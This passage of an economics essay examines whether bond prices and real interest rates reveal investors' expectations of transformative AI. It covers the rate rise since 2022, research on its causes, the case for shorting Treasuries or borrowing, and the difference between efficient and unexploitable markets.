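The 2023 argument started from low rates, but rates have since risen a lot. The US 30-year real rate was −0.4% at the start of 2022 and 1.6% at the end of that year, and it passed 3% in August 2026. Suppose investors gave transformative AI no chance at the end of 2022, and AI explains the whole increase of 1.4 points since then. By the 2023 model, they would now put the chance at somewhat more than 20% over the next two decades. But the rate had already risen two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought high inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes of that rise than AI.

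Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, tried to separate the causes. They studied the natural rate, which is the short-term real rate that should prevail once temporary disturbances have passed. Their four estimates of it come from bond prices, after removing the extra return that investors demand for the risk of holding long-term bonds. From their lowest points in 2020 or 2021 until September 2025, these estimates rose by 1.16 percentage points on average. Christensen and Rudebusch then added up the changes that occurred within a day of each relevant piece of news:

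- 52 events affecting the government's budget: +0.23 points
- 26 releases of major AI models: −0.28 points
- meetings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank: −0.23 points

By this measure, government deficits explain about a fifth of the rise, and even that share is statistically indistinguishable from zero. AI news pushed the natural rate down, as Andrews and Farboodi's work would predict. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise "a puzzle" and suggest looking for global causes, such as growing barriers to international trade and investment.

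Deficits may matter more for long-term yields than for the natural rate. In the same budget windows, the yield on ordinary ten-year Treasury bonds rose by a total of 0.65 percentage points, though this increase was not statistically significant either. When a government has to sell more long-term bonds, investors may demand a higher return regardless of what they expect from the economy. Part of a 30-year real rate of 3% is probably this extra return, which contains no information about AI.

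The timing also counts against AI as the main cause, since most of the rise in the natural rate happened between 2021 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released in November 2022. However, the method can only detect news that investors absorb within a few days. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge that beliefs about AI may spread more gradually, through earnings calls, rumours and everyday use. Their data also end almost a year before the 30-year rate passed 3%.

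AI can raise rates in a more ordinary way, because companies need money to build data centres. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, says this investment was pushing rates up, although a fall in housing investment was offsetting it for the time being. Heavy borrowing in 2026 shows that companies want data centres now, but not that bond investors expect the whole economy to take off. The spending may still indicate what the companies themselves expect. *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) combines it with industry forecasts and infers that expected economic growth is high but very uncertain.

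Federal Reserve officials disagree about the effect of expected growth on interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor, modestly raised his estimate of the natural rate because AI should increase productivity, which gives companies a reason to invest more and households a reason to save less. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to hold down costs and prices, which would let the central bank keep rates lower for some time.

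In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet shown up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). Rates have risen since then, but that may not have changed this much. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, published in August 2026, Klein (2026) used the US productivity boom that began in the mid-1990s as a guide. Output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years during that boom, up from 1.7% before. Klein concluded that real rates were still lower than they should be if new technology was about to bring another sustained boom. Bond investors therefore do not seem to expect even a repeat of the 1990s. The 2023 model would require a 30-year real rate of more than 9% for a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years.

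## Could bond prices be wrong about AI with no profit to be made?

In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues offered two explanations for low real rates. Either transformative AI is probably decades away, or investors are badly underestimating it and anyone who knows better can make a lot of money. Thaler's distinction between the two claims allows a third explanation, that rates are too low but nobody can profit from correcting them. Neither the post nor the academic paper that grew out of it cites Thaler, but much of the later debate was about this third explanation.

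### The case for trusting the bond market

Chow and colleagues write that "the current price is almost certainly wrong" and call it only the best guess, meaning that nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower. In their November 2023 paper, they add that real rates can forecast AI only "to the extent that" financial markets are good at combining information.

Their main reason for trusting the guess is competition among traders, since government bonds trade in some of the largest and busiest markets in the world. If real rates should be three percentage points higher, the error is enormous. The post estimates it for US Treasury bonds using duration, which is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its interest rate rises by one percentage point:

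- Treasuries in private hands: $17 trillion, with an average duration of 4
- loss of value if rates rise by 3 points: 3 × 4% × $17 trillion = $2.04 trillion
- part of this from bonds with more than ten years to run: 55%, or about $1.1 trillion

Traders could not earn a trillion dollars from a trillion-dollar mispricing. To earn that much, they would have to sell every long-term Treasury bond short at today's price, and their own selling would push the price down. A large mispricing can also last when few traders are able to act on it, as Palm's did. For both reasons, sharp traders might leave the mispricing uncorrected, though Chow and colleagues doubt they would ignore so much money.

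The post also gives examples of investors working out things that were not public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors seem to have identified the company responsible before there was conclusive information. In 1954 the economist Armen Alchian, who worked at the defence think tank RAND, noticed that lithium producers' shares had risen by 461% after the announcement of hydrogen bomb tests, and correctly concluded that the bomb contained lithium. Halperin, by then an economist at the University of Virginia, retold the lithium story in the Future of Life Institute podcast *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)* (2025), but called it a "cutesy anecdote" and warned against reading too much into it.

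In both cases somebody already knew the answer, and anyone who traded on it could expect to profit fairly soon. Nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and a bet on it could take decades to pay off. Halperin accepted in the Future of Life Institute podcast that markets are worse at pricing distant events. Four years before a US presidential election, prediction markets often give people who will never win far too high a chance, because a trader who bets against them must lock up money for four years to collect a small gain.

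Even if today's bond price is the best forecast of its future price, it may contain no information about AI. Bond traders could ignore AI until a year before it arrives.

### Two ways to act on short timelines

Chow and colleagues suggest two strategies for readers who expect AI sooner than bond prices imply. These readers can sell long-term government bonds short, which makes money if real interest rates rise. They can also borrow while interest rates are low and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research.

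The case for borrowing rests on the $10 loan from the previous section. The real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so that borrower would owe $10.16 after a year but expect to repay only $5.08.

The post does not present the bond bet as a free lunch. Rates may fall before they rise, and the trader may be unable to keep the position open. If unaligned AI kills everyone overnight, prices will never correct. Chow and colleagues think this possibility should deter only people who both expect such a sudden takeover and strongly doubt that market prices reflect information.

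Jakob (2023) makes a broader objection in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, and AGI is artificial general intelligence). A bet on short timelines ties up an investor's money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. For example, if an asset pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, the payout is worth nothing to its last owner, so nobody should pay the second-last owner anything for it. The same reasoning applies to every earlier sale, so nobody should pay anything for the asset today.

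The bond bet avoids this only if rates rise while money is still useful, so it is a bet that many other people will change their minds in time. Chow, who comments on the forum as tmychow, recommends shorting Treasuries only to people who think investors will catch on "a meaningful amount of time before" AI arrives.

Chow also replied on the authors' behalf that the objection would rule out ever betting against a wrong price, since any trade requires the price to reach its correct value eventually. This is not quite right, because some trades make money even if the price never corrects. In an example from Halperin, who comments as basil.halperin, Google is going to pay a $1 trillion dividend in 2030 and the market has not noticed. Someone who buys the shares cheaply in 2023 will receive the dividend even if nobody else ever notices. Halperin argues that shorting bonds before the end of the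 world is similar. The short seller makes a profit if rates rise first, and otherwise has still taken out a cheap loan and will never have to repay it.

### How much is the cheap loan worth?

Halperin's reply is correct in principle, but a loan that nobody has to repay is only useful to someone who can spend the money before the world ends. Short selling rarely provides money to spend, because the seller normally has to leave the proceeds with the lender or broker as security and add more in case the price rises.

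An ordinary loan can be spent, but it costs more than the government pays. Leaving aside impatience and normal income growth, borrowing at a real rate r is worthwhile only if the yearly chance that the debt stops mattering is greater than 1 − 1/(1 + r). With illustrative rates for private borrowers, this comes to:

- the US government's rate, 1.6%: 1.6% a year
- a loan secured on a house, at 4%: 3.8% a year
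- an unsecured loan, at 8%: 7.4% a year

In Cotra's forecast, the yearly chance of AI arriving rises from 2% to 4%. Someone who accepts this forecast would gain by borrowing at the government's rate, at best break even on the house loan, and lose on the unsecured loan. This calculation assumes that debts stop mattering as soon as AI arrives, which favors the borrower.

Spending early also has limited value. Suppose a person with the preferences assumed in the 2023 model (σ = 1) earns $100,000 this year and next, plans no further ahead, and can borrow at zero interest. The best amount to borrow, and the benefit of doing so, depend on the chance of extinction before next year:

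| Chance of extinction | Best amount to borrow | Benefit, as extra spending this year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $33,300 | $8,900 |
| 5% | $2,600 | $64 |

The benefit falls so steeply because a person who sees less danger borrows less and also gains less on each dollar borrowed. Even for someone who believes there is a 5% chance of extinction within a year, the benefit of borrowing is only about the price of a restaurant meal. Jakob therefore thinks that even the wealthiest investors could not move global interest rates by spending more, and that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save.

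Borrowing could be much more valuable to a charity that funds AI safety, because its later grants may be nearly as useful as its first. But a charity that relies on future donations has little collateral. Halperin's cheap loan benefits some people, but the gain is probably too small and too hard to obtain to attract the money needed to correct bond prices.

### Do the people who set the price think about AI?

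Some readers doubted that bond prices contained any forecast of AI. A commenter on Chow and colleagues' post wrote that traders don't have "any probability for transformative AI at all" in their heads, and that a price can't reveal what nobody has thought about. Another thought that some investors might have estimates for the next five or ten years, but that hardly any had them for the next thirty. A third said that nobody at the trading firm Jane Street bets the firm's money on interest rates for years at a time, and that an employee who wanted to would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars elsewhere.

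Chow replied that many people in finance were thinking about AI. Halperin answered, in the Future of Life Institute podcast, that a price reflects the views of the marginal trader, who is undecided between buying and selling, rather than average opinion. He said this trader is probably better informed than most because people with strong beliefs trade more.

A well-informed minority can set a price only if it has enough money to outweigh everyone who disagrees. Halperin mentioned Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose debates with him had inspired the 2023 post. Aschenbrenner had since started a hedge fund to bet on rapid AI progress, and it reportedly had about $1.5 billion in September 2025. That is less than 0.01 per cent of the $17 trillion of Treasuries in the post's estimate.

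People who expect AI soon also have better investments available than a bet against bonds. Commenters on the forum reported that such investors mostly bought shares in AI and chip companies because they expected higher returns. Chow agreed that shares might be a good way to profit from short timelines, although the authors consider them a poor way to forecast AI. Share prices can therefore reflect much information about AI that bond prices do not. Even if Aschenbrenner's fund makes a fortune, 30-year yields may not reflect what the fund knows.

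Other commenters pointed out that markets normally become more accurate through repetition. A trader who keeps being right earns more money to trade with, and others start to copy the strategy. Transformative AI arrives only once. If real rates begin to rise only five years before it, someone who foresaw it twenty years ahead will have earned nothing from that forecast for the first fifteen. Investors do get some feedback earlier. Those who correctly predicted demand for AI chips have made money and attracted followers, but predicting chip sales is very different from predicting 30% growth or human extinction.

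Commenters' closest recent comparison was the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Some forum members were stocking up on supplies in early February 2020, but American share prices did not begin to crash until February 20. Others replied that investors had sensibly waited for evidence that the virus was spreading widely outside China, and sold as soon as they had it. Even by the critics' account, the market was only a few weeks late. That is mildly reassuring about markets, but it may be weaker evidence about how they price AI, because pandemics had happened before and traders who bet on this one could collect within weeks.

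### The bond bet since 2022

Anyone who took the post's advice to bet against bonds has probably made money. Chow and colleagues suggested selling short a fund called LTPZ, which holds long-term inflation-linked Treasuries and had a duration of 20. The 30-year real rate has since risen from 1.6% to 3%. If the yields on the fund's bonds rose by the same amount, their prices fell by about 20 × 1.4 = 28%.

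The duration estimate of the fall is slightly too large, because each further rise in rates lowers the price by less. A single payment due in 20 years would have lost 1 − (1.016/1.03)²⁰ = 24% of its value. The difference is larger for the three-point rise in the post's example, where duration gives a fall of 60% and the exact calculation gives 44%. Halperin acknowledged in the comments that the post's figures were approximations of this kind.

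The short seller also has running costs, because they must pay the lender everything the bonds earn in the meantime. Suppose the bonds earn a real yield of 2.3% a year plus inflation of 3%, or 5.3% in total. If the broker pays 4% interest on the cash held as security, the net cost is 1.3% a year, or about 5% over three years and eight months. If the broker pays no interest, the cost is about 19%, which is most of the gain.

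A profit on this trade would not show that the trader was right about AI. Short sellers gain from a rise in real rates whatever its cause, and the research described in the previous section attributes little or none of the actual rise to AI. Someone who sold the same bonds out of worry about government deficits would have made the same profit. Halperin said in 2025 that there was no definitive way to tell why rates had risen. One could check whether the shares of AI companies had also gone up, or ask investors what they expected, but a survey measures average opinion, not the views of the marginal trader.

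A loss also wouldn't show that the trader was wrong about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that Treasury yields fell after major AI releases. If AI lowers rates, a trader who correctly predicts its arrival and sells bonds will lose money. And if nobody knows which way AI will move rates, even a trader who knows exactly when it will arrive can't tell whether to buy or sell, so in this case too, bond prices could be wrong about AI with no profit to be made.

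### Efficient or only inexploitable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, drew a distinction much like Thaler's in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He calls a price efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way it will move on average. He calls a market inexploitable if you cannot profit from it even when you can predict which way prices will move on average. Inexploitability is close to "no free lunch". His efficiency is weaker than "the price is right" and closer to the best guess that Chow and colleagues defend.

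Yudkowsky's example is an imaginary town with 10,000 houses for sale. Twenty thousand buyers believe prices can only go up, while 10,000 hedge fund managers expect them to fall. The managers can't sell houses short, so the optimists bid against one another and set the price. But if a house were too cheap, any manager could buy it. Houses in this town can therefore stay overpriced for a long time, but not underpriced.

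Treasury bonds are easy to sell short, so by this standard they should be priced well in both directions. But if Jakob's objection is right, overpriced bonds may still be harder to profit from than underpriced ones. Suppose investors became too worried about AI and pushed the 30-year real rate up to 6%. A sceptic could buy the bonds, earn 6% a year above inflation, and spend the money in the ordinary world they expected. If investors worry too little, those who see the mistake and short the bonds may profit only when money is about to lose its use. So if AI does raise interest rates, high rates would be stronger evidence that it is near than low rates would be that it is far away.

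Halperin finds the market most informative about the next few years because prices are more reliable over short periods. In 2025, Halperin said the market made AI by 2027 seem less likely. But a trader who expects AI by 2027 also has the least time to enjoy any winnings. Halperin does not defer entirely to the market, and reported being "substantially more bullish" than it about transformative AI.

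Whether an outsider should defer to a price depends on why no one can profit by correcting it. Suppose a trader discovered that transformative AI would arrive in 2040. If the trader could make good money from this in the bond market, others would have an incentive to look for the same information. A lack of easy profits would then suggest that the price already reflects what they found, so an outsider should defer to it. But if the trader could only wait for years, or take out an expensive loan and spend a little more, the price would be much the same whether or not anyone had made the discovery. An outsider would then have no reason to change a forecast because of the price.
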